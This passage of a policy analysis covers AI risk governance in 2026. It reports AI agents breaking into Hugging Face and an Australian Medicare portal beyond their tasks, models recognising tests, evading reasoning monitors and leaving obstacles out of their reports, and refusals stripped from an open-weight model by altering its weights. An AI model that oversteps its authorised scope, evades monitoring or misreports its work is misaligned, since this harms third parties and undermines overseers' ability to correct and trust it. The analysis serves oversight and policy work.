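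AISI's percentages also depend on both how often a model tries to attack and how skilled it is, because they count completed attacks. If two models try equally often, the one that is better at hacking will score higher. Testers should therefore report attempts separately from successes. A steady rate of attempts would still be worrying, because more of them would succeed as models improved.

Faulty tests clearly set off several of the incidents but don't fully explain them. A human contractor given an impossible task would normally report the problem, not break into another company to find out how the client marks the work. Real jobs also include impossible tasks and unclear instructions, so faulty tests are a less reassuring explanation than they seem. It is much less certain whether models are becoming more prone to this behavior, because the two main comparisons between models give opposite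 results.

### Why alignment difficulty is so unsettled

Carlsmith's third premise concerns alignment difficulty, or how hard it is to build capable systems whose goals match their developers' intentions. This is probably the least settled technical question in AI governance. No number of successful tests proves that a model will always behave well. If a model completes 54,000 test tasks without a serious violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as one in 18,000, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model given a million tasks a day would commit about 55 violations daily. This upper bound holds only if the model behaves the same way outside the test.

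*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's premises, lists as a precondition that some systems will be able to detect whether they are in training or in use. Models already recognise many tests, so this precondition is at least partly met. A system that behaved well only when it detected a test could get excellent test results until it caused a disaster.

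The most important evidence about losing control of AI would concern systems that don't exist yet. Much of today's alignment training relies on people or other models to judge whether an answer is good, which becomes harder when the judge can't understand the work. A training method could therefore work well on every current model and fail on a later one.

Researchers also do not know what caused the behaviour in July. METR's investigation did not cover how it arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and trace the agents' motives back to their training. If researchers found that rewards for passing impossible tasks had caused most of the behaviour,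 developers could remove those tasks. If the behaviour continued after that, the pessimistic explanation would become more likely.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. But OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that models of this class could evade the company's monitoring of their written reasoning in adversarial conditions. The evidence comes mainly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade this monitoring, so it shows that the model can do so but little about how often it would.

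OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, evaded monitoring better in some of them, and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Mowshowitz, who quotes the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models improve. An optimist could reply that alignment has kept pace with a more capable model. The scores can't show which view is right because they are consistent with both.

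AISI wrote to Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, on 29 November that current safety techniques have significant limitations. It saw no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI said it was highly uncertain whether AI would outpace human control.

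Uncertainty about how hard alignment is makes it difficult to choose a policy. If alignment is fairly easy, a regulator can require every developer to use the methods that work. If it is very hard, no available safeguard would make a sufficiently capable system safe, and governments would have to prevent anyone from building one. If the difficulty is somewhere in between, the risk depends heavily on how much time developers have to solve problems before the next model arrives.

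### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused some of their work because of these incidents. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside companies and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

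OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. In a statement quoted by Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, the company promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It resumed after 11 days, on 1 October, having blocked internet access and repaired the flaws that its own agents had found. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, published the results of a review from earlier in the year. One weakness in the results could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

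A short pause sets a company back only slightly. If the time horizons of its rivals' models double every four months, an 11-day pause leaves it about 6% behind them. But the company can do little in that time beyond repairing the systems around its models, such as by closing a network connection. Discovering why models try to use that connection would take much longer.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because of the model's tendencies. It wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. This is evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a product for safety reasons when no law requires it. However, OpenAI set the standard itself, and the version it released instead, GPT-6.2 Astra, was no better than GPT-6 Astra on most of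 the company's alignment tests.

Governments have mostly responded with questions and plans. UK parliamentarians asked ministers in a letter whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the breach. On 30 November, Burnham proposed an international agreement on the principle that people must always keep control of AI, with independent checks on developers and a duty to report incidents quickly (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He hopes to conclude it at the G20 summit in November 2027. If AI time horizons double every four months, they will be eight times as long by then. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

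### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. Most discussion of them for AI has focused on making the case before release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers also explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it. The incidents of 2026 support that proposal, because most of the harm came from models under test. OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards during training as early as May, two months before the breach.

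A developer could argue that the planned model will be unable to cause serious harm, that it won't tend to cause it, or that its environment will prevent it. The model can't be tested before it is trained, so the first two arguments depend on forecasts and results from older models. The third is easier to support, because the developer can have its best existing agents try to break out of the training environment, as OpenAI did during its September pause. But the new model may be better at escaping than those agents. The developer could therefore train in stages, test the partly trained model at each stage, and continue only while the safety case still holds.

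A company that has already bought the chips for a training run will want its safety case to succeed, and that can bias the argument. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and had missed the dangers that destroyed it. A rule requiring safety cases for training would need reviewers who have the power to stop the training run and don't profit from it.

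## How fast do capabilities spread, and can rules still be enforced afterwards?

Restrictions on a few leading developers can delay the spread of a dangerous AI capability, but usually only for months. Other developers learn to produce the same capability for less money, and some of them publish their models' weights. After that, governments can still watch large data centres and chip sales, but they have little control over what people do with copies of the models on their own machines.

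### Why a lead seldom lasts

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) why capabilities spread even if leading developers don't share their models. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls. More developers can then afford that level (the access effect), and every developer gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, and others reach them later.

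Suppose a capability costs $900 million to train today and the cost falls threefold each year. A developer with $100 million can afford it in two years. By then, the leader's $900 million buys what would have cost $8.1 billion at the start. If budgets stay the same,

lag in years = ln(leader's budget / follower's budget) / ln(annual fall in cost)

The leader's continuing advantage may help defenders fix software flaws first, but it offers much less protection once a follower's model can guide someone through making a biological virus.

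Followers can catch up faster than this formula implies. With costs falling threefold a year, a four-month lag would mean the leader was outspending its followers by only 44%. Followers also benefit from published research, staff who change jobs, and training their models on the output of the leaders' products, and anyone who stole the leader's weights would have no lag.

### Four months, or seven

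The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. Researchers usually measure it by comparing open-weight models with earlier closed ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag of four months since January 2026, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months.

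The average gap was 8 points, which would take almost seven months to close at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year. The frontier had probably risen faster than usual in the recent past. A lag measured in months can therefore change when the leaders speed up or slow down, even if the followers progress steadily.

The lag is somewhat longer for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied Epoch's cyber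 index to the newer GLM-5.3 and found a lag of six to seven months, at the upper end of AISI's range for GLM-5.2.

Safeguards on closed models may explain part of the difference. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of training its Kimi K3 model on the output of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so Fable's output would contain few examples of how to attack a system. If this explanation is right, filters meant to stop misuse also make dangerous skills harder to copy.

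The price of a fixed capability is falling as well. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Later open-weight model | Cost per task | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | 2.5-fold in four months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | 45-fold in five months |

These figures are a good guide to the cost of easy attacks but not of difficult ones, because they leave out tasks that the cheaper model failed. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for instance, did worse than an older, weaker Claude model on AISI's simulated company network. The figures also use the developers' advertised prices.

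### Did the April capability arrive on time?

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. If open-weight models trail by the four to seven months AISI reports, they would be able to do the same between August and November.

One, Kimi K3, did so slightly early. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart, reports that the model finished the attack in one of ten attempts in July. Moonshot then released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Mythos Preview had succeeded three times in April, but with so few attempts the average number of steps completed is more informative. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview in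 April and 28.5 for the best American models by July.

Kimi K3 was further behind at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, it never managed to run arbitrary code, while the leading American models did so for 20 flaws on average. GLM-5.3, released in August, seems to have come much closer. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on the same benchmark, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Those rates of 12% and 14% are far below the 49% that the two government institutes found for the leading models, so the tests probably used different models or settings. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and gains if customers consider open-weight models dangerous.

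A test by the security company Irregular gives some independent support. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model. But when Irregular asked it to find flaws planted in open-source code, about 80% of the successful runs examined relied partly on code memorized in training. Such memorization would help less against a company's private software.

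The forecast was therefore roughly right for some skills. It was too early for others, since Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the frontier as of January or February, before Mythos Preview. None of these results shows an open-weight model matching Mythos Preview at every kind of cyber task.

The capability also spread without most of the safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks in a test by SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.3 does refuse some requests, but Anthropic's researchers weakened those refusals by altering its weights, and the model could still do most of its normal work.

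### What defenders can do in the meantime

The lag gives governments and companies time to prepare, though much less than many of their responses need:

| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| Cyber capability reaches open-weight models | 4 to 7 months |
| Usual period before publishing a software flaw | 3 months |
| California's SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | about 12 months |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to duties for general-purpose models | 52 months |

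A government that starts writing a law when a leading model first shows a dangerous capability will finish too late. It needs to have the powers already and use the lag before the capability spreads to apply them. Even then, if the lag is five months, and evaluators take one month to confirm the capability and agencies take another to agree on a response, defenders have three months left. In June 2026, officials from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations.

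Software users also have less time to install security updates. Anthropic gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about two known flaws, one recently disclosed in Chrome. Kumari reports that the model combined the flaws into a working exploit after running for eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, at a cost of $20.40. At that price, attackers can target anyone who waits a few weeks to update.

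Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, calls the interval an "adaptation buffer". She argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments should use it to strengthen society's defences, because they are unlikely to stop a capability from spreading. Jamie Bernardi and colleagues classify these defences in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). Some make harmful use less likely, some stop it from causing harm, and others limit or repair the damage. Against ransomware, for example, police can pursue the criminals, hospitals can fix flaws in their software, and offline backups let staff restore data if an attack succeeds.

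This approach is weaker where no adequate defence can be ready in time. The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and defenders couldn't have started work on them before they knew the virus. Improving the ventilation of a country's buildings would take years. A few months of preparation would also do little against an AI system that people could no longer control. Pilz and his colleagues accept that governments may have to intervene in the spread of particularly dangerous capabilities, which requires enforceable rules.

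### What governments can and can't observe

The data centres that train frontier models are large enough for governments to find through power records and infrared images, and sales records help trace the chips. But power records don't distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation, and older or smaller training runs use too little electricity to stand out. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly as much as 125 American homes.

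Cloud companies can see more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Suppose 1,000 of a company's 100,000 computing jobs are training runs and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It would correctly flag 950 training runs but also flag 4,950 other jobs, so only 16% of its warnings would be right. The software would probably do worse against developers who disguised their work, but nobody has tested this systematically.

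A developer could also divide a training run among several cloud companies so that each part stayed below a reporting threshold. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the most advanced ones.

Inference is harder to monitor than training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Someone could copy them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little more than two hours. Training also leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that a developer has deleted them all.

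### Which hardware controls exist?

Proposals to govern AI through its chips often mention working tools and untested ideas together. Ansari separates them by rating 20 mechanisms according to how close they are to use:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | cloud billing records, power monitoring, on-site inspections, export controls, suspending a cloud customer |
| Near term, with engineering work | identity checks on cloud customers, a register of chips, software that checks a chip's location |
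| Needs research | meters inside chips that count operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches |
| Speculative | training runs that can start only with several governments' approval |

Location checks are a promising near-term enforcement tool. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It could reveal that a chip had left the country its buyer declared, but not what the chip was doing.

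An international treaty would need to verify much more, and the mechanisms for that are the least developed. Meters inside chips would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, plus another four years to become widespread. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" for AI training and argues that credible mechanisms for it already exist. But the plan includes tamper-proof limits on how many operations a chip can perform, and Ansari classifies the meters needed for this as research. A pause agreed next year would have to rely mainly on inspectors, records and power cuts.

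Any control built into a chip also has to withstand an owner who can take the chip apart. A state laboratory could probably defeat the controls on one chip, but altering thousands individually would be impractical. Ansari therefore recommends designing chips so that tampering leaves evidence for inspectors, as in nuclear monitoring. That wouldn't stop a state from hiding a weakness in the design before the chips were made. Off-switches are also politically difficult, because few governments would want a foreign power, most likely the United States, to be able to disable their data centres.

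### "The Closing Window"

Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether to use it. He considers a system in which countries ban training above a compute threshold, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would make the threshold useless. People could still use existing models. The system would work only while dangerous models need large clusters to train and nobody has trained one.

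Barnett identifies 15 developments that could make restraint harder, and judges how easily governments could reverse each. These are some of them:

| Reversing it would be | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | more efficient training methods, the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult | too many untracked chips, training spread across many small sites, dependence on AI |
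| Possible | tampering with monitors, companies' political influence, refusal to allow inspections |

Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. Barnett concludes that governments should act before there is a clear signal. He recommends that they track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, fund monitoring technology, require developers to report capabilities, and start sharing information with rival countries.

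The difference between training and inference is the strongest part of his argument. A government can monitor a few hundred large training sites, but it can't realistically monitor everyone who has a few chips and a copy of the weights. The evidence on diffusion suggests that this problem would arise within months of a dangerous capability first appearing.

His definition of "catastrophically dangerous" is less convincing. It includes any model that can substantially help develop a directly harmful one, or that someone could modify to do so. AI already speeds up research at leading companies, so a strict reading might include today's best models, and it may already be too late for the simplest form of restraint. A narrower definition would give governments more time, but they would need to know which models meet it.

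Barnett describes the drawbacks of his recommendations as relatively small. This is true of monitoring research and information sharing, but encouraging small buyers to rent chips from large cloud companies instead of owning them would have a larger drawback. It would make chips easier to track, but it would also give those companies power over who can develop AI.

### Would limiting compute also slow new ideas?

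More efficient methods make compute thresholds less effective, but researchers need compute to discover those methods. A limit on compute might therefore slow the discovery of methods that would weaken it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this with 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, estimating how much computation and hardware the original researchers needed for each one.

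Many of these innovations needed very little compute. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, while training Llama 3.1 405B took almost a million times as much. If regulators had limited researchers to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, or to the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019, they would have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

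Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, and all the innovations behind that fall contribute equally. Without half of them, it would fall about 1.7-fold (√3) a year, and a tenfold reduction would take 4.2 years instead of 2.1. That delay would be useful, but it could be shorter in practice because researchers would probably adapt by running smaller experiments.

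The compute used to develop new methods has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that continues, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and a looser limit could then have a larger effect. However, the study counts only published experiments, and it leaves out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and all work on post-training. Its results support the concern in *The Closing Window* that compute limits alone won't hold back efficiency gains for long. They also make the system proposed in that paper more demanding, since governments would have to restrict research as well, and a secret research project is harder to find than a data centre.

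### The case for open models

Banning open-weight models to stop the spread of dangerous capabilities would also remove benefits. According to AISI, organisations can run these models privately without sending data to the developer, adapt them to their own work, and rely on a version that nobody can withdraw, while safety researchers can examine the weights directly. Open models can also help defenders. The Decoder notes that Hugging Face used them to fight off OpenAI's agents in July.

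Open models also make it harder for a few companies or governments to control access to AI. That is a strong reason to allow most releases, but a model that could help someone cause mass casualties would still be a problem. The benefits of publishing, however, can usually be delayed by a few months.

Regulators could allow developers to publish weights by default and require a delay only when tests show a capability that defenders aren't ready for. A six-month delay would roughly double the time cyber defenders have to prepare. But it would have to cover every developer close to the frontier. GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro all came from China, so a delay imposed only by the United States or the European Union wouldn't have stopped their release.

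## Who supplies the technical facts, and who can check them?

AI developers produce most of the evidence about their own models, and outsiders usually need their permission to check it. The main exception is the European Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to demand documents and access to models. But its AI safety unit has only about 40 people and still depends heavily on what developers declare.

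### From a test to a law

A technical finding usually starts as a developer's internal test. The developer chooses which tests to run and which results to publish in the model's system card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. The developer knows the model best, but a bad result can delay its product. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must make named people responsible for overseeing, owning and monitoring risks, and for risk assurance. Those people may work for the company whose risks they check.

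The public version of a report can leave out the most important detail. Anthropic, for example, gave its central estimate of how much AI had sped up its research only in the private version of its August 2026 risk report.

Outside evaluators can correct some of this, but they see only what the company allows. The company may also limit what evaluators publish, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment, so readers have to take many of the evaluators' conclusions on trust. Evaluators who want to work with the company again also have a reason to soften their criticism.

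Government institutes can bring in security specialists and test models before release. But the UK AI Security Institute depends on developers' cooperation, and the UK government wants their investment, for instance in the AI Biosecurity Lab.

Scientific assessments combine many findings, so readers don't have to rely on one company or one unusual result. But they take time to write, and events can make them out of date within months, as the break-in at Hugging Face did to part of the International AI Safety Report.

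Legislators then have to turn an uncertain finding into a definition that a court can apply, which can mean replacing a range of estimates with a single number, such as 10²⁵ FLOP. Legislators also respond to other pressures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the AI Act's implementation.

| Source of facts | Access | Independence | Legal power |
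|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | full | none | decides on release, within the law |
| METR | whatever the company agrees to | nonprofit, but needs companies' cooperation | none |
| UK AI Security Institute | some models before release, by agreement | public body of a government that wants AI investment | none over developers |
| EU AI Office | can demand documents and models | public body, exposed to political pressure | fines, corrective orders, recalls |
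| EU Scientific Panel | mainly through the AI Office | members can't work for model providers | advice and formal alerts |
| International AI Safety Report | mostly published evidence | many experts, with advice from governments' nominees | none |

### What the Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It can also interview a company's staff during an investigation.

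The Commission normally begins by asking for information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq. The Commission is building secure test environments for this purpose, etailment reports. The first requests went out in late August, on the 29th according to Mondaq, but on the 24th according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

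OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents about their agents' attacks on other organisations. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). In November, almost four months after gaining its powers, the Commission asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

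It is also unclear how far those powers reach. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover models that are still being tested. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agrees that it doesn't cover the test itself, but says it applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could investigate the Hugging Face break-in but might have no power over a badly designed test until something had gone wrong.

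### Forty officials and sixty advisers

Days before enforcement began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. The official figure is slightly higher. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The AI Office was also adding 38 people to monitor companies, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), though it is unclear how many will work on safety.

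In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so a unit of 40 would have just over one person per model. The policy organisation Pour Demain recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Epoch's median projection for that year is 235 models above 10²⁶ FLOP, which is ten times the EU threshold. Even 160 people would then have to cover more than one of these models each on average, plus the smaller ones above the EU threshold.

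The EU AI Office has been slow to recruit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. The Commission has since filled the adviser's post with Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying AI systems, as it announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

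The Scientific Panel has 60 members, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They advise on how to classify and evaluate models, and can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk. At least 80% come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway or Switzerland, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Members can't be employed by a model provider or have a contract with one, and they must declare their interests publicly (Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*). These rules make the advice more trustworthy, but exclude the people who know the newest models best.

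### Three months without a fact

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It read non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Emails and text messages later released to parliament give the sequence, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in Australian time:

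| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 15 September | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

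People made several decisions in the meantime without knowing about the breach. In July, OpenAI gave its agents the cybersecurity benchmark that led to the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI had noticed what happened in June, it would have had about three weeks' warning that its agents might attack outside systems to complete a task. Services Australia kept a vulnerable portal online for 88 days.

OpenAI had this evidence by mid-August. When it restarted its largest training run on 28 August and launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, customers and most governments had to judge both steps without the evidence. The EU's AI Office probably also lacked it when drafting its first questions. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company notified the Australian government, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce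 mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but he accepted that it should have shared partial information sooner. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

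Information was also delayed and softened inside the Australian government. Nobody at Services Australia saw the email for almost 36 hours. Officials rated the impact "low", and a briefing for their minister said the incident had no regulatory implications. About two months later, the government announced a new AI regulator because of it. The officials were probably right that little data had leaked, but they had assessed the damage to one portal. The more important fact for policy was that an agent had broken in without being told to.

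### Would a duty to report have helped?

IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* describes how Australia dropped its plan for mandatory AI safeguards in December 2025 and set up an AI Safety Institute without statutory powers. After OpenAI's Medicare breach, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the new regulator could penalise companies that don't report incidents rapidly or that refuse independent checks. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 and hasn't settled the reporting deadline. It hasn't released the full review, so the public can't check the evidence behind the plan.

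If OpenAI had been required to report within three days of discovery, it would have had to send its email by day 57 instead of day 83. Most of the delay came before discovery, because OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done. A duty to report therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor. OpenAI has since begun monitoring its agents in real time during training, and Kwon said this allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

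The person receiving the report has to act quickly too. The portal stayed online for about 135 hours after the email arrived. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, says attackers now typically need about ten hours to exploit a newly detected flaw.

Companies also need a reason to report incidents that nobody else has noticed. Suppose that reporting one costs a developer $5 million in lost business, and that there is a 5% chance of outsiders discovering it anyway. Judged on money alone, reporting is the better choice only if

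loss if caught > cost of reporting / chance of discovery = $5 million / 0.05 = $100 million

If legal protection for companies that report promptly cuts the cost of reporting to $2 million, the loss needed to make reporting worthwhile falls to $40 million. If whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery to 20%, it falls to $25 million even without that protection. A fine of €15 million would be too small in all three cases, but a fine of 3% of turnover would be enough for a company with $10 billion in annual sales.

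Australia expects to give companies some protection for timely reports. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels. Employees and contractors can report anonymously, and companies that build on somebody else's model can complain about its provider. Members of the public have a separate tool, but it doesn't cover breaches of the duties specific to general-purpose models, so information about those breaches will come mainly from insiders and business customers.

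Legal duties may already affect whom companies tell first. OpenAI and Anthropic informed the European Commission of their July incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Enforcement of the AI Act was about to begin, and the Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Australia had no such law. OpenAI may have had other reasons for treating the two governments differently. Both companies have told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

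### Putting outsiders inside the company

An evaluator working inside OpenAI might have seen the Medicare breach in August. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These promises are voluntary, and their usefulness will depend on the terms. For example, an evaluator who could read the incident log but needed the company's permission to disclose it would not have helped Australia.

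Companies object that evaluators could leak trade secrets. The usual answer is to give evaluators full access but have them publish only their conclusions. This protects the company but makes the conclusions hard to check. A regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality could receive the full report. The evaluator could also publish a list of what the company withheld and how much that affected the result.

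Security is a more serious concern, since every person with access to a model's weights or to unfixed software flaws is another target for spies. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the company's own computers, and they seldom need a copy of the weights. Incident reports pose a similar risk if they reveal an unfixed flaw. The developer can avoid this by telling the affected organisation and the regulator at once and the public later.

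An evaluator who depends on a company for money or access may also become too sympathetic to it. In July the EU's AI Office showed experts from 19 organisations a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, says evaluators should be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. The AI Office says its views may change as the field develops. Developers could also pay into a common fund and let the regulator choose the evaluator, so that a company could not hire a lenient one.

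OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day, and using about 7,000 chips, to search its records for past misbehaviour by its agents. No public evaluator could afford to repeat that, but an auditor can test a company's claims with a sample. If one run in 10,000 contains a serious violation, an auditor who examines 30,000 random runs has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one run in 10 million does, the auditor would need to examine about 30 million to have the same chance. Sampling can therefore expose a common problem cheaply, but it won't find every organisation that an agent has attacked.

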